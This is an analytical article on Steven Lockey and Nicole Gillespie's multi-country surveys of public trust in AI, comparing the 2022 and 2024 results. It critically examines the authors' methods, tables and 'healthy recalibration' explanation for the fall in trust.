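# Steven Lockey's findings on the decline of public trust in AI after ChatGPT

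## How the team measured trust in AI before ChatGPT

Public trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is how willing ordinary people are to rely on AI systems, whether by acting on a system's output or by giving it their data. Researchers mostly measure it with surveys. Steven Lockey and Nicole Gillespie have run one series of surveys since 2020, first at the University of Queensland in Australia and then at the University of Melbourne. They questioned people in 17 countries in late 2022, just before OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, and repeated the survey there about two years later. By then people were using AI more, but they were less willing to rely on it and more worried about it.

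How surprising that is depends on what the team means by trust, and on which way trust was heading before ChatGPT arrived.

Lockey studied how trust breaks down before he studied trust in AI. According to his University of Queensland staff profile, *Dr Steve Lockey*, his 2017 doctoral thesis at Durham University examined the role of emotions when a company violates its customers' trust and then tries to repair it. His main case was the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the carmaker fitted diesel cars with software that cheated pollution tests. He joined Queensland's business school in August 2019. The AI findings are joint work. Lockey is first author of the first report in the series, Gillespie is first author of the later ones, and the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* credits both with leading the most recent survey.

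### The surveys and who paid for them

Lockey, Gillespie and Curtis surveyed 2,575 Australians between 24 June and 21 July 2020 for the first report, *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020). A second report, in June 2021, covered more than 6,000 people in Australia, the USA, Canada, Germany and the UK. The team ran a third survey in 17 countries in late 2022 (the "2022 survey" from here on) and published it in 2023. A fourth round, in 47 countries, came out in 2025.

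KPMG, the accounting and consulting firm, has been a partner in all four surveys. The University of Queensland's project page, *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, says the 2022 survey was funded by an Australian Government research grant to the university's AI group and a grant attached to the KPMG Chair in Organisational Trust, the post Gillespie held. The page names five KPMG advisers and states that the university's researchers led the design, conduct, analysis and reporting, though one of the advisers, Ali Akbari, is also the last of the report's five named authors. For the latest round, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, disclose funding from KPMG International, KPMG Australia and the University of Melbourne, and state that the university team carried out the research independently.

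None of this is a reason to think the percentages are wrong, and it isn't obvious whether KPMG would prefer a high trust figure or a low one. But the firm sells advice on managing AI, so the reports' recommendations, which tend towards more governance and assurance, deserve a little more caution than the numbers.

### What counts as trust

Before running the larger surveys, Lockey, Gillespie and colleagues reviewed the existing research in *A Review of Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. They called the literature fragmented and wrote that little was known about the vulnerabilities different groups face. Vulnerability matters because management researchers commonly define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else. A patient who trusts a surgeon, for example, lets the surgeon operate, knowing it could go badly. The team applies the same definition to AI. People trust an AI system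 when they are willing to be vulnerable to it, by relying on its output or sharing data with it, because they expect it to work well.

Trust in this sense is different from liking AI, approving of it or using it. In the 2020 survey, only about a third of Australians were willing to trust AI systems, yet when Lockey and colleagues asked about acceptance, 42% said they accepted AI, 28% tolerated it, 16% approved of it and 7% embraced it.

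The trust scale in that survey had eight questions. Some asked how willing respondents were to rely on information from an AI system, such as a recommendation or a decision, and the others asked how willing they were to share information with one. Respondents chose from seven answers, ranging from "completely unwilling" to "completely willing", with "neither willing nor unwilling" in the middle. The team counted the bottom three answers as unwilling, the middle one as neutral and the top three as willing.

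| Australia, 2020 | Unwilling | Neutral | Willing | Mean (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on an AI system's output | 40% | 29% | 31% | 3.7 |
| Share information with an AI system | 45% | 27% | 28% | 3.5 |

A mean of 4 would be neutral, so the average Australian was slightly unwilling on both questions, and a little more so on data. The first component, willingness to rely, is the trust measure the team later compared before and after the release of ChatGPT.

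The middle answer makes these results easy to misread in a headline. When Gillespie and Lockey write that a majority is "wary" of trusting AI, they are counting neutral people along with unwilling ones. On the scale for AI systems in general, 69% of Australians in 2020 were not willing to trust AI, but only 39% were unwilling and the other 30% were neutral. The share of people who trust AI can also fall without anyone becoming unwilling to trust it, if enough people move from "somewhat willing" to "neither".

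Alongside trust, the team measures perceived trustworthiness, a belief about the system that involves no commitment from the respondent. The first part is ability, meaning whether the system performs well and gives accurate output. The second, which the 2020 report called "integrity and humanity", covered whether developers build AI on sound ethical principles such as fairness, whether AI is transparent about the data it collects, and whether it upholds people's rights. In the later surveys, this part covers whether AI is safe and ethical to use. People rated ability higher in Australia in 2020 and across the 17 countries in 2022, and Gillespie and colleagues found the same pattern in the latest round.

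A person can rate AI as trustworthy and still decline to trust it without contradiction. Suppose someone thinks that software for screening job applicants is accurate on the whole. They risk nothing by believing this, but if they let the software judge their own application, its mistakes could harm them. Sharing data adds a risk that has little to do with accuracy, since a system can be right every time and still leak what it stores. The overall rating of trustworthiness is also an average, so high marks for ability can raise it even when doubts about safety decide whether the person will rely on the system. Gillespie and colleagues use the same distinction to explain why some people use AI because it helps them perform, yet distrust its wider effects.

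### What people had in mind in 2020

The early surveys also asked how much people knew about AI, which affects how much weight the trust scores deserve. In 2020, only 51% of Australians had heard anything about AI in the past year, and 61% reported a low understanding of it. Of the 78% who used social media, 59% did not know that it involves AI. Many respondents were therefore rating their willingness to rely on a technology that they already used every day but had barely thought about.

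Answers also varied with how AI was used. The survey covered AI in general and its use in healthcare, policing, human resources and financial investment. Willingness to trust was lower for these specific uses (27%) than for AI in general (31%), and unwillingness was higher (46% compared with 39%). Support was strongest for medical uses such as diagnosing disease and weakest for human resources.

The sample came from a commercial research panel, a pool of people who have signed up to answer surveys. Lockey and colleagues matched it to the Australian population on age, gender and state. A common concern about panels is that people who volunteer for online surveys are more comfortable with technology than everyone else, which would particularly bias a study of attitudes to AI. The team had one rough check on this. In their sample, 43% had downloaded COVIDSafe, the Australian government's contact-tracing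 app, against 44% in a separate national survey by the Australian National University. This is somewhat reassuring, though people may install a government health app during a pandemic without being keen on technology.

In the same report, more than 70% of Australians said they would be more willing to use AI systems if there were assurance mechanisms, such as independent ethics reviews, certification and codes of conduct, which are supposed to show responsible use. The question was hypothetical and easy to agree with, so the result is weak evidence of what people would do.

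The five-country study found similar results with a broader sample. The University of Queensland's *Australians lack trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reported that 72% of people don't trust AI. Australians were more pessimistic about jobs, with 61% expecting AI to eliminate more than it creates, compared with 47% across all five countries. Gillespie attributed the distrust to low awareness and understanding of when and how organisations use AI. If she was right, distrust could be expected to ease over the following years as people got to know the technology.

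### The survey just before ChatGPT

For the 2022 survey, the team questioned more than 17,000 people, again through online panels, with a nationally representative sample in each of 17 countries. These were the UK, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Finland, Estonia, the USA, Canada, Brazil, South Africa, Israel, India, China, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia. The researchers picked them because they lead their regions in AI activity and readiness, so the pooled results describe relatively AI-ready countries, not the world as a whole.

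Respondents answered about AI in general or about its use in one of four areas: healthcare, public safety and security, human resources, and recommender systems that suggest products or content to consumers. In the later 47-country survey, the team randomly assigned each respondent one application, and Gillespie and colleagues describe the methodology of the two surveys as consistent. With random assignment, a difference in trust between medical AI and hiring software, for example, reflects the application and not who chose to answer about it. None of the four areas was generative AI, which produces text or images on request and which few people outside the field had used in late 2022.

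The main result was that 61% of people were wary of trusting AI, meaning they were ambivalent or unwilling, while 39% were willing. As in Australia two years before, people trusted AI more in healthcare than in human resources.

The University of Queensland reported that 85% of respondents expected AI to bring a range of benefits. However, 73% were concerned about its risks, and only half thought the benefits outweighed them. Cyber security was the top concern globally. Optimism and excitement were common, but 49% said they were worried. While 39% thought existing laws and safeguards were enough to make AI safe, 71% believed it needs regulation, a majority view in every country surveyed except India.

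Trust differed widely between the countries pooled in these figures. People in Brazil, India, China and South Africa trusted AI more than people in western countries did, and were more convinced that its benefits outweigh its risks. Within countries, trust was higher among young people, the university-educated and managers. In Australia, 42% of people with a degree trusted AI, compared with 27% of those without one.

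The team also built a statistical model that linked trust in AI to four "pathways". The institutional pathway covers laws and safeguards, along with confidence in the governments and companies that develop and use AI. The other three are the benefits people expect, their concerns about risk, and their own understanding of AI and skill with digital technology. The institutional pathway had the strongest link to trust, followed by expected benefits, and this pattern held in all 17 countries. Belief that current laws were adequate had also been the strongest predictor of trust among Australians in 2020. The model shows who tends to trust AI, but because it is based on answers people gave at a single time, it can't show whether changing the laws would change anyone's trust.

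### Trust was rising before ChatGPT

The team had earlier data for five of the 17 countries (Australia, the UK, the USA, Canada and Germany), and a chapter of the 2023 report compares them. Trust in AI had risen since 2020 in all five, as had awareness of AI and use of common applications that contain it. People's belief that laws and safeguards were adequate had not changed, nor had their confidence in the organisations that develop, use and govern AI.

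The headline share of people not trusting AI fell from 72% in the five-country study to 61% in 2022, but this difference doesn't reliably measure how much trust rose. The 2022 figure includes Brazil, India, China and South Africa, where trust was higher to begin with, so some of the apparent improvement comes from adding countries.

The Australian figures allow a fairer estimate. Since fewer than half of Australian adults have a degree, the 42% and 27% figures imply that under 35% of the country trusted AI in 2022. The comparable figures in 2020 were 31% for AI in general and 27% for specific uses. Trust therefore rose by at most seven or eight points, and quite possibly half that, and most people were still unwilling to trust AI or undecided.

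The team's own model doesn't easily explain this rise in trust, because its strongest predictor of trust stayed flat. Awareness and use of AI did increase, which fits the knowledge pathway and Gillespie's 2021 remark that distrust came from unfamiliarity. On that evidence, one could reasonably have predicted in November 2022 that trust would keep rising once hundreds of millions of people had tried AI for themselves.

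Still, two surveys are weak evidence of a trend. The first dates from the opening year of the pandemic, when many attitudes may have been unusual. The five countries surveyed both times are all rich and western. The other twelve have no earlier reading, so nobody can tell from these surveys whether trust in India or Japan was rising, falling or steady when ChatGPT came out.

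## What changed between the 2022 and 2024 surveys

The 2024 survey included all 17 countries from the 2022 survey. Gillespie and colleagues questioned 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, about two years after ChatGPT's release, with just over 1,000 respondents in each country. As in 2022, they used online panels and matched each country's sample to its adult population on age, gender and region. Professional translators translated the questions into local languages, and other translators translated them back into English as a check. The team also excluded people who rushed through the survey or failed its attention checks.

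The samples matched the population less closely in some countries than in others. People over 65 made up 10% of the sample but 17% of the population in China, and 11% of the sample but 18% of the population in Israel. Samples in emerging economies also tended to include too many graduates. In India, 87% of respondents had a university degree, so the Indian results describe educated Indians who answer online surveys.

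### How the team compared the two years

The 2022 and 2024 surveys put the same questions to different people, a design called a repeated cross-section, so they measure change in a population rather than in individuals. The team can show that fewer Japanese people were willing to rely on AI in 2024 than in 2022, but it can't tell who changed their minds, or whether the people who took up ChatGPT were the ones who became more cautious.

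The comparison also covers only part of each survey. Both times, the team assigned each respondent a single topic, but they dropped public safety and recommender systems after 2022 and added generative AI in 2024. Gillespie and colleagues compare only the three topics that appeared in both surveys: AI in general, AI that helps doctors diagnose and treat patients, and human resources AI, which helps managers decide whom to hire and promote.

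The 2022 survey had no questions about ChatGPT and similar tools, so the fall in trust isn't a fall in trust in those tools. But people answering about "AI in general" in late 2024 may well have had ChatGPT in mind, and the description of AI's uses that they read beforehand began with generating text, images and videos. Even where the wording of a question stayed the same, people may have pictured something different when they read it.

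Where the team had added or removed questions from a scale, it recalculated the scores for both years using only the questions that matched or nearly matched. It counted a change as significant only at p<.001, meaning that a difference that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times if nothing had really changed. A stricter threshold than the usual one in twenty makes sense because the country tables contain 221 comparisons (13 measures for 17 countries). At one in twenty, about 11 would look significant by chance alone.

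A single country's percentage can easily move five points between surveys by chance, while the figure for all 17 countries would move only about one. These estimates assume the team divided respondents evenly between topics, so that roughly 600 people per country in 2022 and 750 in 2024 answered about one of the three shared topics. The 17-country figure is a simple average of countries, so Estonia counts for as much as India.

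### Why the headline figures mislead

The headline share of people willing to trust AI was 39% in the 2022 survey and 46% in the 2024 survey, which looks like a rise in trust. In its media release, the University of Melbourne put the 46% close to a statement that people had become less trusting since 2022, but gave no earlier percentage for comparison.

The change in the countries surveyed explains only part of the seven-point rise in the headline figure. In 2024, 57% of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, against 39% in advanced ones. Emerging economies made up 4 of the 17 countries in the 2022 survey and 17 of the 47 in the 2024 survey. If every country had the average for its group, the 17 countries would come out at 43% and the 47 at about 46%, so the new countries account for only two or three points of the rise.

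Adding generative AI made little difference to the average either. In 2024, 44% of people were willing to trust it, compared with 45% for AI in general, 42% for human resources AI and 52% for healthcare AI.

The discrepancy seems to come mostly from how willingness was measured. The 2022 headline figure was 39%, but on the matched questions about relying on AI, 52% of people were willing. Both figures come from the same survey, so a change in public opinion can't explain the gap. The 52% covers fewer applications, uses only the questions that the team could match, and measures willingness to rely on AI but not to share data with it. If these choices can move the 2022 result by 13 points, the seven-point difference between the 2022 and 2024 headline figures is not evidence of a rise.

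The university's release also opens by stating that more than half of people are "unwilling to trust AI", but that figure includes the 19% who were neutral as well as the 35% who were unwilling.

### Trust fell and worry rose

On the matched questions, willingness to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43%. The other main attitudes moved in the same unfavourable direction.

| 17 countries, matched questions | 2022 | 2024 | Mean score | Countries with a significant change |
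|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing to rely on AI | 52% | 43% | 4.3 to 4.0 (out of 7) | 12 fell |
| See AI as trustworthy | 63% | 56% | 4.8 to 4.6 (out of 7) | 13 fell |
| Say benefits outweigh risks | 50% | 41% | 4.4 to 4.1 (out of 7) | 15 fell |
| Worried about AI | 49% | 62% | 2.6 to 3.0 (out of 5) | 15 rose |

Gillespie and colleagues give the 2022 mean for worry as 2.4 in their text but 2.6 in their country table. The 17 country scores in that table average 2.6, so the figure in the text is wrong and makes the rise in worry look larger than it was. The country scores for willingness to rely, perceived trustworthiness and the benefit-risk balance all average to the published overall figures.

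A drop of 0.3 on a seven-point scale could take nine percentage points off the share of willing people because so many people score near the middle. The team counts everyone above the midpoint of 4 as willing, and in 2022 the average respondent was only just above it. Suppose the scores form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, which is a plausible spread for a scale like this. Lowering every score by 0.3 points then cuts the share above the midpoint from 52% to about 43%.

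The nine-point change is real, but the average respondent went only from very slightly willing to trust AI to neutral. The change doesn't mean that one person in eleven turned against AI.

When the team compares countries, it reports a difference only if country accounts for at least 3% of the variation in people's answers. It doesn't apply this rule to changes over time, reasoning that even a small shift in a whole population can be informative. With the same assumed spread of scores, the year of the survey accounts for only about 1% of the variation in willingness to rely on AI, so the fall would not have met the 3% threshold. Dropping the rule seems fair, because a fall of nine points in two years is large for public opinion in 17 countries, though people within each survey differed from one another far more than the average changed between surveys.

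General worry also rose more than concern about particular risks. Respondents rated their concern about each of several possible harms, such as job loss and misinformation. The average rose from 3.3 to 3.4 out of 5, with significant increases in nine countries. General worry rose by 0.4 on a scale of the same length. The percentage for worry includes anyone who was at least "moderately" worried, so much of its rise may come from people moving from slight to moderate worry.

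### Countries changed in different ways

Japan had the largest fall in respondents' willingness to rely on what AI systems told them, from 43% to 21%, but its score for perceived trustworthiness hardly changed, from 4.5 to 4.4.

In Israel, the share of people who saw AI as trustworthy fell from 68% to 52%, the steepest drop of any country, while the score for willingness to rely on it fell only from 4.2 to 4.0.

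Brazil changed the most overall. Worry rose from 49% to 75%, willingness to rely fell from 67% to 53%, and the share of people who thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks dropped from 71% to 44%. Concern about the listed risks rose most in the Netherlands, from 67% to 85%, and general worry there rose by more than 20 points.

Across countries, larger increases in worry did not consistently come with larger falls in trust. Worry rose by more than 20 points in Estonia and Finland, but neither country had a significant fall in willingness to rely on AI. China was the only country where worry fell, from 2.6 to 2.4, but willingness to rely on AI also fell there, from 5.3 to 4.9. The causes of rising worry were probably not the only reasons people became less willing to rely on AI.

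South Korea was the main exception to the shift toward more negative attitudes. It was the only country where excitement about AI rose, with the share of people who felt excited growing from 57% to 75%. Excitement fell in 11 countries, including France, where it dropped from 58% to 35%. Koreans also became slightly more worried about AI, while their scores for willingness to rely on it and for how its benefits compare with its risks did not change.

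The team found no clear difference between advanced and emerging economies in how attitudes changed. Indians and South Africans still trusted AI far more than Germans or Canadians did in 2024, but trust fell in Brazil even though it had started high.

### Use at work rose, though by an uncertain amount

The share of employees who said their organisation used AI rose from 34% to 71%, with increases in all 17 countries. This is the largest change in the comparison but also one of the least certain, because the team asked the question differently in each survey.

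In 2022, employees could answer "yes", "no" or "don't know". In 2024, they chose from five answers, from "not at all" to "to a very large extent", and the team counted anything above "not at all" as use. (An endnote gives this range as 2 to 4 on the five-point scale, which would leave out the heaviest users and is presumably a mistake.) Someone whose company used AI in only one part of the business might reasonably have answered "no" or "don't know" in 2022 and "to a small extent" in 2024, even if nothing at the company had changed.

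In the full 47-country sample, 77% of employees said their organisation made some use of AI, but 30% chose "to a small extent" and only 47% chose anything higher. If answers in the 17 countries split in the same proportions, about 43% of employees there reported moderate use or more. In the extreme case, where every "small extent" respondent would have answered "no" in 2022, the rise would be from 34% to 43%. The true increase is probably well above that, but 37 points is not a reliable measurement of it.

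The 2022 answers suggest that the yes-or-no question missed some AI use. That year, 54% of employees said they used AI in their own work, 20 points more than the share who said their organisation used it. In Japan the figures were 49% and 21%. Some of these employees may have been using their own tools, but the gap had closed by 2024, when 67% reported using AI and 71% said their organisation did.

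The rise in employees' own use of AI, from 54% to 67%, is more believable. The team also measured this slightly differently in the two surveys, so it compared any use, however rare, rather than regular use. The increase was largest in the USA, Canada, the UK and Australia, where 34–37% of employees used AI in 2022 and 58–66% did in 2024. Use barely rose in some other countries, such as Finland (56% to 57%) and Japan (49% to 51%), the country where willingness to rely on AI fell most.

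Employees also became less willing to trust AI for work purposes. The average score fell from 4.5 to 4.3 out of 7, and Gillespie and colleagues found a meaningful decline in 10 countries. In Brazil, the share of employees who trusted AI at work dropped from 77% to 56%, although more of them were using it. In nine countries, employees rated their organisations lower on supporting and governing responsible AI use. Finland had the largest fall, from 52% to 41%.

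### What stayed flat

Views on regulation barely changed. In both surveys, 71% of people thought AI needed regulating, and the average score for whether current laws and safeguards were adequate was 4.0 out of 7. Fewer people saw the safeguards as adequate in nine countries, including Germany, where the share fell from 41% to 31%. Korea's score rose from 3.4 to 4.0, which offset much of the effect on the average.

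People attached more importance to assurance mechanisms, such as human oversight and independent checks, in 2024 than in 2022. The share who said these would make them more willing to trust an AI system rose from 72% to 80%. The team reports significant increases in all 17 countries, but in its table Brazil's score falls from 5.9 to 5.6. The same table gives an overall rise from 5.0 to 5.6, but the 17 country scores for 2022 average 5.3, so the increase is probably about half the published size.

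Although AI uptake was rapid between the two surveys, self-reported knowledge of AI averaged 2.6 out of 5 in both. It rose in a few countries, most clearly in Estonia, where the share of people reporting at least moderate knowledge went from 26% to 50%, and in Brazil, where it went from 38% to 63%. The team also lists China among the countries where knowledge rose, but its table shows China's score falling from 3.5 to 3.1.

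A more objective test gave the same result. The team asked people whether certain common technologies use AI, and 44% in 2022 and 46% in 2024 were unaware that social media does. The "awareness" column in the country table appears to show the share of people who were *unaware*, so a higher number there means less awareness.

Perceived benefits also changed little. In 12 of the 17 countries, people expected about as much good from AI in 2024 as they had in 2022, and in the other five, expectations rose or fell only slightly. The benefit-risk balance therefore got worse mainly because people became more concerned about the risks.

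The comparison also does not show that perceived benefits grew. The reports on the 2024 survey discuss at length the benefits people had seen for themselves. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, for example, reports that 73% of people had experienced a range of benefits from AI. That figure covers all 47 countries in 2024 only, and the report gives no 2022 figure beside it.

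The 73% also comes from only part of the sample. Gillespie and colleagues explain in an endnote that they put the question only to respondents who had some experience of the application assigned to them. This was 59% of those assigned AI in general, 50% for generative AI, 21% for human resources AI and 18% for healthcare AI. The four groups were about equal in size, so only around 37% of the sample answered the question.

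## Why the authors think trust fell, and how far their data support them

Gillespie, Lockey and their co-authors think trust fell because more people used AI after ChatGPT came out and discovered its faults along with its abilities. Their main example is "hallucination", when a chatbot invents an answer and presents it as fact. Someone who has caught a chatbot doing this has good reason to check its next answer, and the authors call the drop in trust in AI at work a "healthy recalibration". More broadly, they suggest that hype about AI may be giving way to a more realistic view of it.

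Some of the 2024 results fit this account. Among people with experience of the AI application they were asked about, 54% had experienced or observed inaccurate results, the second most common of 13 negative outcomes. Of employees who used AI, 56% said they had made mistakes at work because of it. Earlier research also supports the mechanism. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, reports that trust in an algorithm falls quickly once people see it make errors, especially on tasks that seem easy. A chatbot makes this kind of error when it writes a fluent legal summary but cites a case that doesn't exist.

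In an endnote, Gillespie and colleagues add that ambivalence is normal early in the adoption of a powerful technology, until standards, norms and regulation develop. If they are right, trust could recover later.

Lockey's own public remarks have mostly been about adoption and education. In 2023 he told Momentum, the University of Queensland business school's magazine, that AI had changed so much in a few months that 2023 looked like a watershed year for mainstream adoption. He also stressed education, awareness and engagement. In April 2025 he discussed the new results on the radio programme The Wire. The summary in 2SER's *Australian AI literacy and trust levels among the lowest worldwide* (2025) focuses on low AI literacy, inappropriate use at work and the need for more regulation, governance and education.

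### How people can use AI more and trust it less

Gillespie and colleagues point out that people rate AI's ability more highly than its safety. In 2024, 65% thought AI systems gave accurate and reliable output, while 52% thought they were safe and ethical to use. In Finland, half of respondents thought AI provided a helpful service but only a third thought it was safe and secure. A person can therefore use a chatbot every day to draft emails, where a mistake does little harm, while doubting that AI is good for society.

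People may also feel they have no choice but to use AI. In the survey, 48% of employees worried about being left behind if they didn't use it. Among employees who never used it at work, only 12% gave distrust as a reason, while 58% said the tools weren't helpful or necessary for their job. Everett and colleagues describe a similar gap between what people say and what they do. In one cross-cultural study, people said they trusted moral advice from AI less than advice from humans, but they changed their judgements about equally after hearing either.

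This explains how high use and low trust can coexist, but not why trust fell, because people already rated ability above safety in 2022. If hallucinations were the cause, ratings of ability should have fallen since then, but the team published only a combined trustworthiness score for the two years.

One detail does favour the hallucination account. In 2024, people were more willing to share information with AI systems than to rely on their output (57% against 48% for healthcare AI, with a similar gap for other applications). If privacy fears were the main reason for people's reluctance, one would expect the opposite.

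### The four-pathway model

The team used structural equation modelling to fit an updated version of its 2022 model to answers from 46,524 people in the 2024 survey. This method estimates several relationships at once and allows for measurement error. "Trust" in the model combines how willing people are to trust AI with how trustworthy they think it is.

| Pathway | What it measures | Link to trust |
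|---|---|---|
| Institutions | Belief that laws and safeguards are adequate, and confidence in the organisations that develop and use AI | 0.62 |
| Motivation | Expected benefits of AI | 0.23 |
| Knowledge | Understanding of AI, skill in using it, and AI training | 0.11 |
| Uncertainty reduction | Concern about AI's risks | −0.08 |

These coefficients are in standard deviations, so with the other pathways held equal, someone who scores one standard deviation above average on the institutional pathway would score 0.62 standard deviations higher on trust. Together, the model's predictors account for 79% of the variation in trust between people.

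Gillespie and colleagues warn against inferring causes from these figures, but elsewhere in the report they call the pathways "drivers" and describe their "influence" on trust. The influence could easily run the other way, since someone who already trusts AI may assume that the laws around it are adequate. Most respondents can't have been judging the laws themselves, because 83% knew of no law, regulation or government policy on AI in their country. The questions also overlap. One of the four on safeguards asks whether there are enough to make the respondent comfortable with the use of AI, which is close to asking whether they trust it. The 0.62 therefore probably overstates how much better laws would raise trust.

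The model also explains very little of the fall. Average ratings of safeguards and knowledge were the same in both surveys, and expected benefits barely changed. Concern about risks rose by only 0.1 on a five-point scale. Assuming a standard deviation of one point, the model predicts that this rise would lower trust by 0.008 standard deviations. Willingness to rely on AI fell by roughly 25 times as much, about 0.2 standard deviations, using the spread of scores assumed earlier.

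Confidence in the companies and governments behind AI, which is part of the institutional pathway, may have dropped, and that could account for the unexplained part of the fall in trust. The team published no comparison of this confidence between the two surveys. But for the institutional pathway to explain the whole fall alone, its score would have had to drop by about a third of a standard deviation, even though the safeguards part of it held steady. The model also leaves out general worry, which rose much more than concern about specific risks.

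The authors could fairly reply that a factor can change everyone's trust over time without explaining why some people trust AI more than others. Genes, for example, account for most of the difference in height between people in a rich country, but better nutrition made whole populations taller. If chatbots became familiar in all 17 countries over the same two years, they could have lowered trust everywhere without showing up in a model of individual differences. But then the model can't count as evidence that they did.

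### Did trust fall most where use grew most?

If using AI made people more cautious, willingness to rely on it should have fallen most in the countries where use grew fastest. The appendix to the 2025 report gives each country's scores for both years, which allows a rough test. A correlation of −1 would mean a perfect match between rising use and falling willingness to rely on AI, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

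| Change from 2022 to 2024, across 17 countries | Correlation with change in willingness to rely |
|---|---|
| Employee use of AI | 0.01 |
| Self-reported knowledge of AI | −0.14 |
| General worry about AI | 0.05 |
| Concern about specific risks | −0.29 |
| Perceived adequacy of safeguards | 0.30 |

Growth in use is almost completely unrelated to the fall in reliance. Employee use rose by only two points in Japan, where the reliance score fell most, by 0.7. It rose by 29 points in the USA, where the score fell by 0.3, the average for all 17 countries.

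But this is a weak test. With 17 countries, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.48 in either direction to be statistically significant, and none of these is. The scores are rounded to one decimal place, which matters because most of the changes are under half a point. A single country can also shift the result. Without Japan, the correlation for use becomes −0.20, which is at least in the direction the authors would expect.

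Employee use is also a poor measure of exposure to AI. It leaves out retired people, students and anyone who tried ChatGPT only at home, and it counts someone who used AI once the same as someone who used it daily. In China and India, 89% of employees already said they used AI in 2022, so the figure had little room to grow even if many of them later took up chatbots.

The same appendix allows a fairer test, because the authors apply the phrase "healthy recalibration" specifically to trust in AI at work, and the survey measured both trust and use at work among employees. Across countries, the changes in trust and use correlate strongly, at 0.75, but this counts against their explanation because trust held up best where use grew most. In the USA, trust rose slightly, from 4.1 to 4.2 out of 7, while in Japan it fell from 4.2 to 3.6. Brazil had the next largest fall, from 5.2 to 4.7, and employee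 use there rose by only eight points. Adjusting for how much each country's employees trusted AI in 2022 lowers the correlation only to about 0.7.

The best reply is that trust also affects use. Employees who lose trust in AI may not take it up, which could have held back adoption in Japan. Brazilian employees, 77% of whom already used AI in 2022, may have had longer to find its faults. Country averages also can't show what happened to any individual. Still, the pattern is the clearest in the country data, and it counts against the idea that use itself made people cautious. It would be less surprising if using chatbots tends to reassure people. *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper by Carson, Luong and Seifert (2026), suggests this in its subtitle, which describes interacting with generative AI as feeling safe while remaining risky.

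### Did people learn about AI's limits?

The authors' explanation also requires people to have learned something about AI between the surveys. But self-reported knowledge of AI did not change, nor did awareness that social media uses it. Even if the public had learned a lot, the model would predict a rise in trust, because it shows that people who understand AI better trust it slightly more.

The knowledge questions are broad, though, covering whether people feel informed about AI and understand when it is being used. Someone could learn that chatbots make things up without feeling any better informed, especially when the technology is changing so quickly. This is a good reply, but the authors still have no direct evidence of learning.

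People also expected nearly as much benefit from AI as before, which is odd if hype was wearing off. The fall in excitement fits the authors' explanation better.

The role of generative AI is hard to check because it wasn't one of the three applications the team compared. The authors could argue that chatbots changed how people thought about AI as a whole. This is plausible, since *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) describes university students as a group whose trust closely tracks their attitudes to AI. If chatbots did have this effect, trust should have fallen more for "AI in general" than for medical AI, because respondents read a specific description of medical AI before answering. The team has the data to test this but reported only the combined change.

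### Employees who don't check AI's output

Gillespie and colleagues write that people have moved to "a more considered reliance" on AI. But in the same survey, 66% of employees who used AI said they had relied on its output at work without evaluating it, and 72% had put less effort into their work because they could rely on AI. Only about half said they regularly engaged critically with AI, for example by verifying its output or considering its limitations.

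The 66% is less alarming than it sounds because it includes 24% who said they did this "rarely", leaving 42% who did it at least sometimes. Skipping a check is also sensible when a mistake would be harmless or obvious. The team has no comparable figure for 2022, so it can't rule out that employees have become more careful since then, even if many are still careless.

The survey offers some support for that. In a second model, covering employees at organisations that use AI, those who trusted AI more engaged with it less critically (a coefficient of −0.24), while those who had experienced negative effects of AI at work were slightly more critical (0.06). Both results fit the authors' explanation, though the second effect is tiny. Knowledge and skill in using AI were more strongly associated with critical engagement (0.41).

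The survey shows that many people have come across AI's errors and that people who trust AI less tend to check it more, but it doesn't show that discovering those errors lowered trust between 2022 and 2024.

### Other explanations

News coverage could have made people warier of AI whether or not they used it. *Why people don't trust AI and what to do about it*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, blames distrust on hype about AI's dangers, much of it from leading AI companies that compared their technology to nuclear weapons. It adds that many people hear "higher productivity" as code for layoffs or more money for the boss.

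The 2024 survey gives this explanation some indirect support. Inaccurate results were the second most common problem people had experienced, but they ranked only tenth among 13 concerns. Cyber security ranked first, with 85% concerned, although only 44% of those asked had experienced or observed a problem with it. People's fears evidently don't depend only on their own experience. But the researchers didn't ask where those fears came from, and people may worry less about errors they know how to catch.

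Distrust of the organisations behind AI is another possible explanation. Computing's *The age of mistrust, and why it's AI's biggest problem* argues that people don't trust institutions and private companies to introduce AI in ways that benefit them. This fits the strong institutional pathway in the model. In the 2024 survey, 36% of people in advanced economies had low confidence in big technology companies to develop and use AI in the public interest, compared with 16% in emerging ones. No comparison with 2022 has been published, so it is unclear whether that confidence fell.

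A change in what people mean by "AI" could also explain some of the fall. Someone who pictured a film recommendation in 2022 and a chatbot in 2024 might give a lower score the second time without trusting any particular system less. This is the hardest alternative to rule out, and it overlaps with the authors' account, since chatbots would be the cause in both cases.

Differences in wording and samples are less convincing explanations. The team compared only matching or nearly matching questions. If the 2024 sample had been gloomier in general, its answers should have been gloomier throughout, but support for regulation and the average rating of safeguards stayed the same, and expected benefits changed little. Small differences in wording or in who joins online panels could still account for a point or two of the nine-point fall.

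The authors' explanation is plausibly part of the reason trust fell, particularly among people who tried chatbots and caught them making things up. But a general change in how people saw AI, spread by news and conversation as well as by use, fits the country figures better. Such a change could have affected Japanese workers who had never used ChatGPT.

### Whether lower trust is a problem

People who want AI adopted quickly tend to see low trust as an obstacle. The DeepLearning.AI article says the field must win back society's trust. In the University of Melbourne release, KPMG's global head of AI, David Rowlands, says AI can reach its full potential only if people trust it, and links this to the firm's "Trusted AI" services.

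Others worry more about too much trust. MIT Sloan Management Review's *In AI We Trust* warns that AI can give wildly incorrect results at almost any time. It quotes Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, as saying that people's old habit of trusting technology by default doesn't really apply to systems like ChatGPT.

Gillespie and colleagues say that lasting adoption of AI depends on trust, but they warn against treating the lower trust in advanced economies as a deficit. They call this lower trust "appropriate rational caution" given the current state of AI and its governance. They want people's trust in a system to match how reliable it is.

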